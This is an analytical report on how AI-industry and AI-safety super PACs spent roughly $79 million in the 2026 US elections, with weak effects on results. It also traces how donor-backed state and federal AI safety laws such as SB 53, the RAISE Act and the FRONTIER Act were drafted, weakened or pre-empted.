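AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, but it is hard to name one seat that their money clearly decided. By the summer, both super PAC networks had backed many primary winners, but many of those candidates would probably have won anyway. In November's close races, Republicans mostly lost and Democrats mostly won, whichever network had backed them. The money also became a campaign issue, most damagingly for a Republican senator in South Carolina.

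### Primaries first, then safe seats

The $79 million total comes from Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that Transformer's tracker stood at $72.3 million on 6 November, with $27.9 million from industry super PACs and $44.4 million from super PACs that favour stricter rules. The $44.4 million includes spending by the Public First network, the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. The last two draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and campaign mainly against candidates they see as allies of the AI industry.

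The side that had raised less spent more on elections, because Leading the Future kept much of its money. The spending gap may be smaller than it looks, since Transformer's tracker seems to miss some industry spending. The tracker shows $3.2 million for the industry's candidate in South Carolina, while *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports $4.8 million.

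Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reported very different totals: over $29 million from groups that promote AI and $21 million from groups sceptical of it. Rouhandeh named only two candidates who had received more than $1 million from the sceptics. Alex Bores, who received far more, was not one of them. The count therefore appears to exclude Bores, who had lost his primary in June, which would explain most of the difference.

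These totals cover only congressional races. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future also funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. The Texas Tribune reported that a Meta-backed super PAC spent over $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas.

Sledge found from FEC records that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly on races whose outcome was in doubt. They then became much more cautious, and by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had suggested that the biggest spending might still be to come.

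Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group critical of corporate election spending, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres. That is probably part of the explanation, but a popular industry might have made the same choice. Advertising seems to move more votes in primaries than in general elections, and the parties spend heavily on close races in the autumn. A network that wants friends in both parties also has little to gain from helping one of them win control of Congress. Supporting a candidate in a safe seat is a cheap way to earn goodwill from someone who will certainly vote on AI laws. The unspent $20 million fits either explanation, since a donor who wants to frighten legislators needs money in reserve.

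### New York's 12th District

The two networks' only large direct contest was the Manhattan Democratic primary to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future had pledged in November 2025 to stop Bores, who had pushed for the stronger version of New York's RAISE Act. Outside groups spent more than $40 million, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

Published figures for the AI money range from $21.3 million to $27 million. Most of the difference comes from which groups each source counted:

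| Who paid | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | $8.1 million | Against Bores |
| Public First network | About $15 million | For Bores |
| Other AI-safety super PACs | About $4 million | For Bores |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | $10 million | For Micah Lasher |
| Everyone else | At least $3 million | Various |

The first two rows come from Sataua. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the total for Bores from all AI-safety super PACs at $19 million, which leaves about $4 million from groups outside the Public First network. Sledge's total of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks and is about $2 million less than Sataua's figures for them, perhaps because Sledge and Sataua assigned some committees differently. Bloomberg's gift must have gone to an outside group, because nobody may give a candidate that much directly.

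Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, was a distant third.

Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost, but the winner, Lasher, held a similar position on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". If Lasher votes on AI as Bores would have, the $27 million that both sides spent on Bores will not have changed any votes in Congress.

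The result was also poor for AI-safety donors. The $19 million for Bores was about two-thirds of the nearly $28 million that super PACs on their side had spent nationwide by late June. They had hoped to show that a champion of AI regulation could win with their help. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that they had missed that chance.

Some of Bores's allies think the attack helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin credits the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. In an interview summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores said more modestly that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

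The attack made Bores better known and gave him a story to tell about powerful opponents. But it also brought in $19 million of supportive spending, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Candidates who start out unknown also often rise in the polls as voters learn who is running. Nobody can separate the effects of these causes in a single race. The strongest evidence for Calvin's view may be that Leading the Future's co-leader, Josh Vlasto, took no credit when asked about Bores's defeat and talked about the group's policy goals instead.

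In Utah that week, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, won his race for the state Senate after months of criticising AI super PACs. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Both results give politicians less reason to fear such defiance, though neither proves that voters reward it.

### "Data Center Darline"

The industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other close general election. Darline Graham, a Republican, joined the Senate in July to fill the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support her, by Sataua's count. Other counts are lower. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a figure of nearly $4.1 million.

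Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. A group supporting Democrats, which Rouhandeh describes as another dark money group, ran an advertisement claiming that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign". A New York Times/Siena poll in late October had the candidates tied at 48%. Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%, in a state that usually elects Republicans easily.

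Typical advertising effects would not have saved Graham. At about $200 per vote, the average that Sides and colleagues estimated for Senate races, $4.8 million would win about 24,000 votes. Even if all of those votes came from Andrews, the margin would have moved by less than three points in a state where about 1.7 million people vote in a midterm. Graham lost by more than four points, and some of the money had gone to her primary runoff.

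It is harder to tell whether Graham lost because of the money. The attack would have decided the race if it moved about one voter in 45 from Graham to Andrews, which is possible in a year when data centres were so unpopular. But Graham had said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers", and Andrews could have attacked that position even if AI donors had spent nothing in the state.

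### November's losses followed party lines

Graham was one of many Republicans who lost with AI money behind them:

| Candidate | Race | Network | Spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana's 1st | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina's 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
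| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida's 25th | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida's 25th | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama's 2nd | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas's 35th | Public First | Over $1 million | Lost |
| Alex Mealer (R) | Texas's 9th | Public First | At least $234,000 | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | Public First | About $270,000 | Won |
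| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado's 8th | Public First | $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

Gage lists three more Democrats who won with Public First's support: Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Across these 13 candidates, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so party alone would have predicted every result except Ricketts's.

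Democrats had a very good year, gaining more than 40 House seats, so the results in the table can't be treated as a contest between light and strict regulation. The industry's record looks worse partly because it favoured Republicans. By Rouhandeh's count, groups promoting AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Another such group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million supporting Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

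Florida's 25th District was the only race in the table where the two networks backed opposing candidates. Public First spent about three times as much there as Leading the Future but lost because its candidate was the Republican.

The Public First network had set out to find Republicans who would support AI safeguards, but after these losses it will have few new ones in the next Congress.

### Why win rates mislead

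By July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, according to CNBC, and 25 had won their primaries. Two were still awaiting their primaries, and one, former Illinois congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost.

Whether this is impressive depends on how many of the 26 would have won without help. Suppose each had a 90% chance. The probability that all 26 would win is 0.9 multiplied by itself 26 times, or about 6%. The probability that exactly 25 would win is about 19%. So the network had roughly a one-in-four chance of doing this well even if its money had no effect at all. The answer changes a lot with the assumed starting chance:

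| Chance of each candidate winning without help | Expected wins out of 26 | Probability of 25 or more wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20.8 | 2% |
| 90% | 23.4 | 25% |
| 95% | 24.7 | 62% |

If most of the network's candidates had an 80% chance of winning, its record would be good evidence that it had either helped them or spotted strengths that others missed. The record is not evidence of either if most were near-certain to win, and Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who rarely lose.

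The network was similarly cautious in some open seats. Tom Sell, a Texas Republican, won 40% of the vote in the first round of his primary, more than double the share of any rival, before Leading the Future's Republican arm spent anything in the race. It then spent about $579,000 in the opening weeks of the runoff, which he won. The money is more likely to have helped Chris Gober, another Texas Republican, win. The same super PAC paid for nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf in a crowded primary.

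The same caution applies to Public First's record. It had backed candidates in 11 races by July, and all but Bores had won. If each candidate had started with a 90% chance, the network would have had about a 70% chance of winning ten or more races even if its money did nothing. One of its winners was Valerie Foushee, the Democratic incumbent in North Carolina's 4th District. Transformer reported that she received over $1 million in support from the AI-safety side and won her primary in the spring. Her victory doesn't show whether she needed that support, though $1 million is a lot for a House primary and an incumbent can need help against a serious challenger.

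A win rate also gives every race equal weight. White's *Election results* found that crypto and AI money together had achieved its aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of the dollars had gone to the winning side because some of the largest sums were spent on losing campaigns. The race in New York's 12th District is one loss out of 11 for Public First, but it took most of the money.

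Fairshake said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, but this figure is misleading because most of its candidates were already favoured to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

The perfect record on the other side of the AI fight is no more reliable. Gage credits the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with defeating all 11 of their targets. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total was ten candidates, nine of them Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The national swing can't explain his defeat, but it is only one race. Gage warns against confusing the effect of the money with that of the swing.

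### Ads that left out AI

Most of the networks' advertisements did not mention AI. One for Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" and referred only to technology investment that would "defeat China". Another said that Jessica Steinmann, also a Texas Republican, would promote American innovation. The super PACs also have uninformative names, such as American Mission and Defending Our Values.

The Texas Tribune links the ads' silence about AI to polls showing that most voters distrust AI and don't want data centres nearby. An industry donor who praised AI on television would therefore risk hurting the candidate. This is a weaker explanation for the ads of AI-safety donors, because their position is popular. Those donors probably avoided the subject because voters cared more about other issues. Rogelberg cites a survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though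 it had risen faster than any other.

The Nation (2026) compares the use of ads about subjects other than AI to the approach of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby that has spent heavily in primaries on ads about subjects other than Israel. This can be a sensible way to win a seat, but a legislator who won after voters saw ads about Trump, immigration or prices can't claim that those voters endorsed national AI rules.

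Opponents of the industry talked about technology much more openly. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran ads attacking technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

Polls gave them good reason to. In September, CNN found that more than 75% of Americans were worried about the growth of AI, and Gallup found that seven in ten opposed data centres in their own area. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 29th place, because a voter can call a dozen issues major, and many more people were hearing about data centres by November. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which carried no party labels.

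But these polls measured opinions of AI, and someone who fears AI may still vote for a candidate whom AI investors support. The Times/Siena poll did measure support for Graham, who had a lot of AI money, after opponents had publicised it. She was level in a state where she should have been ahead, but the poll could not show how much her donors, her views on data centres or the national mood contributed to that result. A better survey would describe the same candidate to everyone and tell only a randomly chosen group that AI investors had paid for the ads.

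### The donors step back

Greg Brockman decided not to give Leading the Future a second $25 million during the primaries, long before the losses in November. In May he had said in an interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, Stan reports.

Brockman's stated reason was the distraction for people at OpenAI, not doubts about whether the ads worked. OpenAI employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and the Guardrails Alliance later claimed that pressure from inside and outside the company had changed his mind. If so, the backlash influenced him through his colleagues rather than through voters. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so staff opinion may restrain their executives more than unfavourable polling would.

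Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in October and said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026) reported the remark in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* on 5 October, a month before the election, so Altman can only have been judging the primaries and the public mood. He also had an interest in separating OpenAI from a super PAC that was embarrassing the company. His remark is better evidence that the spending had become unattractive to OpenAI than of its effect on votes.

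Other industry donors did not pull back. Axios reported that the venture capitalists behind Leading the Future had given all of the $25 million it raised in the first quarter. After the election, the network promised a "multi-cycle effort" and pointed to 2028. Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might," though his side had lost its most expensive race.

### Failure, stalemate or fear

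The losses in the Bores, Graham and other races are strong evidence that the money failed if its aim was to win close contests. But most of the sums were too small for failure to be surprising, since half a million dollars would usually move a House race by a fraction of a point. Leading the Future probably helped a few candidates like Gober into safe seats, where they may vote on AI laws for many years. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told the Texas Tribune that the super PACs were trying to "elect kindred spirits", not to change anyone's mind. By that standard, the primaries were a modest success.

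A second possibility is that the two sides' spending cancelled out, but this can't explain much beyond New York's 12th District, because the two networks rarely spent in the same races. It may have happened in the 12th, where both spent large but unequal sums against each other. In June, Kovacevich called that race the only one in which both sides had fought over the same candidate. By November, both had also spent in Florida's 25th and North Carolina's 1st, but much less.

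The networks could still cancel out by making each other's threats less frightening. As Kovacevich describes it, Leading the Future wants politicians to know that it will attack them if they push for AI rules without consulting the industry, while Public First wants them to know that it will defend them. A legislator who believes both messages has no reason to change position.

The third possibility is deterrence, which election results can't show. Before the primary, White told Michigan Public that a major aim of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center expects policymakers of all kinds to listen to an industry that has spent so much, and thinks some may fear angering it.

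That threat looks weaker than it did a year ago. In Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Calvin said that Leading the Future had entered the Manhattan race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians didn't seem to fear. Calvin works for an AI-safety group and has an interest in this being true. But the 130 races with ads against technology companies support the claim, since frightened candidates would have avoided the subject.

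Fairshake's reputation suffered too. Sherrod Brown, whose 2024 defeat had become the standard warning to other politicians, was elected to the Senate again in 2026 despite $64 million in crypto spending against him. White argues that much of Fairshake's influence depended on politicians' fear of it. The AI networks had copied Fairshake's strategy and benefited from some of that fear.

The evidence so far suggests that AI money probably helped a few candidates in open primaries, had little effect in November, and frightened fewer politicians than its donors had hoped. The last claim is the least certain, because legislators who drop a bill out of fear have no reason to say so.

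### Votes that could settle it

The next Congress, which meets in January 2027, should give better evidence. Federal pre-emption is the most useful subject to watch because the networks disagree about the terms and most members have taken a position. The three explanations predict different voting patterns:

| Explanation | What should happen in votes on pre-emption |
| --- | --- |
| The money failed | Members vote as their party, district and earlier statements would suggest, with or without AI money behind them |
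| The two sides cancelled out | Members whom only one network is likely to help or attack move towards that network, and members within reach of both stay where they were |
| Deterrence | Members who received no AI money move towards the industry's position, especially those who fear a primary challenge |

Both networks say they could accept pre-emption in return for safeguards, so a vote for such a compromise would show little about the influence of either. A bill that overrode state laws and put almost nothing in their place would be a much better test. Ted Lieu, who helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, told CNBC that members of both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing", so a member who had shared that view and then voted for such a bill would need to explain the change.

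Researchers would also need to know where members stood before Leading the Future appeared in August 2025. The Senate's 99–1 vote that July against freezing state AI laws is a poor baseline, because supporters of a freeze, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clear the freeze would fail. Statements, bills and co-sponsorships from before August would be better.

Votes by the members the networks favoured most will be the easiest to misread as evidence of influence. Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat to receive over $1 million from groups promoting AI, by Rouhandeh's count, and he already leaned towards the industry's position. If he votes for pre-emption, the money may have rewarded his opinion without changing it. Votes by members who had called for strict AI rules and then received nothing from either side would be better evidence of whether the money had an effect.

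Democratic leaders may never allow a vote on pre-emption alone. Evidence that election spending influenced members would then have to come from earlier stages, such as sponsors withdrawing their names or committees removing penalties. Ordinary lobbying could also cause those changes. Fear of election spending should grow as the 2028 primaries approach and be strongest among members with a serious challenger, so looking at when the changes happen and which members make them would help to separate the two causes.

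## Has AI-safety money changed AI law, and will the changes last?

AI-safety money has probably influenced what American AI laws cover more than how strict they are. Groups funded by safety donors drafted bills on catastrophic risk and found legislators to sponsor them. Industry lobbying then helped remove most of the provisions that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. The laws that passed mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. Those duties will probably survive in some form, but the state laws that contain them are less secure because the main AI safety bill in Congress would override those laws.

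| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's AI order (2023) | Made developers report on their most powerful models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Would have added safety duties and liability | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reporting | Cut back in March 2026; starts in January 2027 |
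| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus yearly outside audits | Starts in January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act | Rules against discrimination by AI systems | Replaced in May 2026 before it took effect |
| Federal freeze on state AI laws | Would have blocked most of the above | Failed twice in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal safety rules that override the state ones | Introduced in July 2026; not passed |

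### An order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and share the results of their safety tests. RAND staff, whose AI work Open Philanthropy was funding, supplied drafts for these requirements. But the White House had its own reasons to act. ChatGPT had come out eleven months earlier, and leading companies had promised the government in July 2023 to test their models before release.

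Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Republicans had promised this in their platform, arguing that the order held back innovation, so the attacks on RAND's funding were at most a minor cause.

Some of the policy outlasted the order. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and so does the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that Trump signed his own order on AI safety and cybersecurity in June 2026, days before House members released a draft AI bill. Trump's order asked developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their strongest models. Researchers funded by safety donors could claim some credit for keeping the idea under discussion, but the more immediate cause of Trump's order was probably Mythos, an Anthropic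 model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

### California's veto and its smaller law

SB 1047 is the clearest case of safety donors' money helping to produce a bill. One of its official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to follow the rules led to a catastrophe.

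OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. In August 2024 Wiener weakened it, partly at Anthropic's request, by dropping a planned state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before harm occurred. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their uses.

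Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended starting with transparency. Wiener built SB 53 around that advice. Late amendments cut the fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed the reporting rules and removed outside audits, according to the nonprofit news outlet San Francisco Public Press. As amended, the bill requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only if the theft leads to death or injury. An early warning would be useful because thieves with the weights could strip out the model's safeguards.

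Nobody outside the process can tell which company asked for which change. Wiener did not answer a request for the records, and officials withheld them under an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. The Tarbell Center, whose largest donor is Open Philanthropy, gave a grant for the outlet's reporting, which clearly favours the stricter text. But the amendments are public, so readers can easily check the outlet's account of what changed.

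Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53 and was the only major AI company to endorse it. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs that support candidates friendly to the industry. That money was for the 2026 elections, so it could have influenced SB 53 only as a threat.

SB 53 is therefore a partial success for safety donors. They had backed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, and lost, but the argument over it made the weaker SB 53 easy for the governor to accept. Without SB 1047, California might have passed nothing on catastrophic risk in 2025, though it might have passed something similar a year or two later, since the largest developers had already promised to publish safety plans.

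### How New York cut back the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before either of the main super PAC networks existed, so neither influenced that vote. But Leading the Future existed by the time Governor Kathy Hochul had to decide whether to sign the bill.

A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. Hochul first proposed replacing the whole of RAISE with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators won some provisions back, and Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

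| | Original | After the deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Developers that spend heavily on computing | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Unsafe models | Developers may not release them | No ban |
| Theft of a model's weights | Always reported | Reported only if it leads to death or injury |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours (California allows 15 days) |
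| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Most of the comparison comes from San Francisco Public Press. The row on audits comes from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which attributes the audits' removal to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) notes that the new revenue test also leaves out well-funded start-ups with few sales, along with many Chinese developers.

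Hochul received money from both sides while she was deciding on RAISE. In October Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, co-hosted a fundraiser with AI experts and software engineers that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election. She later raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, a Leading the Future donor. Another group with Andreessen Horowitz's support spent over $100,000 on online ads and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that RAISE would destroy jobs. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists.

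These sums are small for New York, and the companies also had an argument that a governor could repeat in public. Lobbyists argued for uniform state rules so that the industry would know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). California had given Hochul a text that the industry already found acceptable. Trump was also preparing an order against state AI laws, which made it riskier for New York to stand out.

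Public support did little to protect the bill's details. A poll found that 84% of New Yorkers backed RAISE, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received were in favour. That probably made a veto unattractive, but few voters would learn that the definition of a "safety incident" had changed. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new state office to oversee AI. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, which was arguably true in December 2025, when the standard was low.

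### Illinois brings back the audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The audit requirement that New York dropped became law in another state within about seven months.

The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, opposed it, the Daily Herald reported. AI safety organisations backed it, StateScoop noted, but so did Anthropic and OpenAI. The main objection came from TechNet, a group of technology executives, whose representative said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

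The two companies' support may explain more than donations do. A legislator who votes for a rule that the two best-known AI developers accept takes little risk, whatever Meta's super PACs might do. But by September OpenAI was opposing a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic and safety groups supported, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. That bill would require outside evaluators to assess the models themselves for catastrophic risk every four months. Illinois auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan can still pass.

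Groups funded by safety donors can fairly claim to have kept the idea of audits under discussion after two defeats. Public First's money is a less likely cause of the Illinois vote, because the network spent mostly on congressional races and no published figures link its spending to that vote.

### Colorado's law was not really a safety donors' law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, which most AI-safety donors have treated as a separate problem from AI safety. Critics sometimes link the law to effective altruism through one of its sponsors, Manny Rutinel. Transformer reports that Rutinel has ties to the movement and that Anthropic employees gave his campaign for Congress over $160,000. The Public First network also helped his campaign, but this support came two years after the law passed. Rutinel's bill to protect whistleblowers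 at leading AI companies was much closer to the donors' interests, and it failed.

The repeal is still evidence of how durable AI laws are. Businesses complained about the cost from the start, and legislators delayed the law before it took effect. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law, according to LawFuel. The department argued that the law compelled speech and forced companies to take race and sex into account, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* explains. Three days later a judge approved an agreement to pause enforcement.

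Legislators then replaced the law by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The new version drops the rules for "high-risk" systems and gives people information and certain rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). White House pressure was only part of the reason for the change. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between consumer groups and businesses, and Governor Jared Polis had never been a strong defender of the original law. According to EPIC, a privacy group, he had even supported a ten-year federal freeze on state AI laws.

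Colorado's law was unusually weak by the tests for durability because nobody had yet benefited from it. No applicant had used it to challenge a decision, and companies that had put off complying gained from every delay.

### Congress fails to block the states

Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. The first attempt, the ten-year freeze, was part of a large tax and spending bill, and the Senate removed it in July. In November they looked for another bill to carry similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They tried to add it to the annual defence bill but gave up in December.

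AI-safety groups lobbied against both attempts, but they were a small part of the opposition. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the freeze, along with hundreds of state legislators and public interest organisations. Many of them wanted to protect children, consumers or states' powers. The coalition also had the advantage of defending the status quo.

Congress turned pre-emption down a second time even though the AI industry already had a political fund in place and legislators knew about it. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million at the end of the year, according to NOTUS.

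Trump responded with an executive order in December 2025 telling the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that went beyond a "minimally burdensome" approach. An order can't override a state law by itself, but it can send the Justice Department to court, as it did in Colorado, whose law the order had singled out. A leaked draft of the order had also attacked SB 53.

### A federal bill that overrides and strengthens

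Pre-emption made more progress once its supporters offered something in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have displaced some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's abilities had motivated her. If so, that announcement did more to advance a federal bill than Anthropic's first $20 million gift.

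The draft borrowed heavily from the states. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, noted that the draft's disclosure and reporting rules resembled those of all three state frameworks and that it expanded the Illinois audits. Donors who had paid for state campaigns were thus influencing Congress indirectly, and this may turn out to be the main effect of their work.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. It would work in tiers:

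- Anyone who trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold must publish a report on its abilities and risks, and report serious incidents.
- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan that meets federal standards, and have an auditor check each year that they follow it.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a federally licensed evaluator, who judges whether their safeguards are good enough.

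The evaluator must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary can then suspend the model for 45 days, or for 90 days after a full written finding. The 90-day suspension can be renewed with a new written finding. Fines reach $1 million per violation per day for ordinary breaches and $10 million for defying a suspension.

The bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. The bill would therefore end all three laws, but it would put most of their requirements into a federal statute with much larger fines. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that Brad Carson co-founded, called the bill an improvement on the prior proposal that still needed "critical changes" (ARI's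 *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026)).

It is one of dozens of AI bills before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic was meanwhile circulating a bill of its own. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the main terms, which differ from the FRONTIER Act's in two important ways:

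| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Blocking a dangerous model | The commerce secretary can act first, and the developer can then appeal | The department must first win its case in a federal court |
| State laws overridden | Catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

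The last row is nearly the same for both, so critics had less reason to object to the override than to what Anthropic offered in exchange. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, because no other agency could suspend one. This matters to Anthropic in particular because, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

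The FRONTIER Act would also make its suspension power the only federal way to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophe. But suspension is much faster than a lawsuit, and speed matters most when the danger is imminent.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company had turned its published ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and that the text left out some things Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it. His argument is the better one, because legislators tend to treat a safety company's draft as the strictest version worth considering, just as Hochul treated SB 53 once the industry found it acceptable. Anthropic promised to rewrite the section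 on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

Later that month, Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report relies on unnamed sources, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or a weaker bill. If the report is right, one company had something close to a veto over a bipartisan deal.

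### What else could explain these laws

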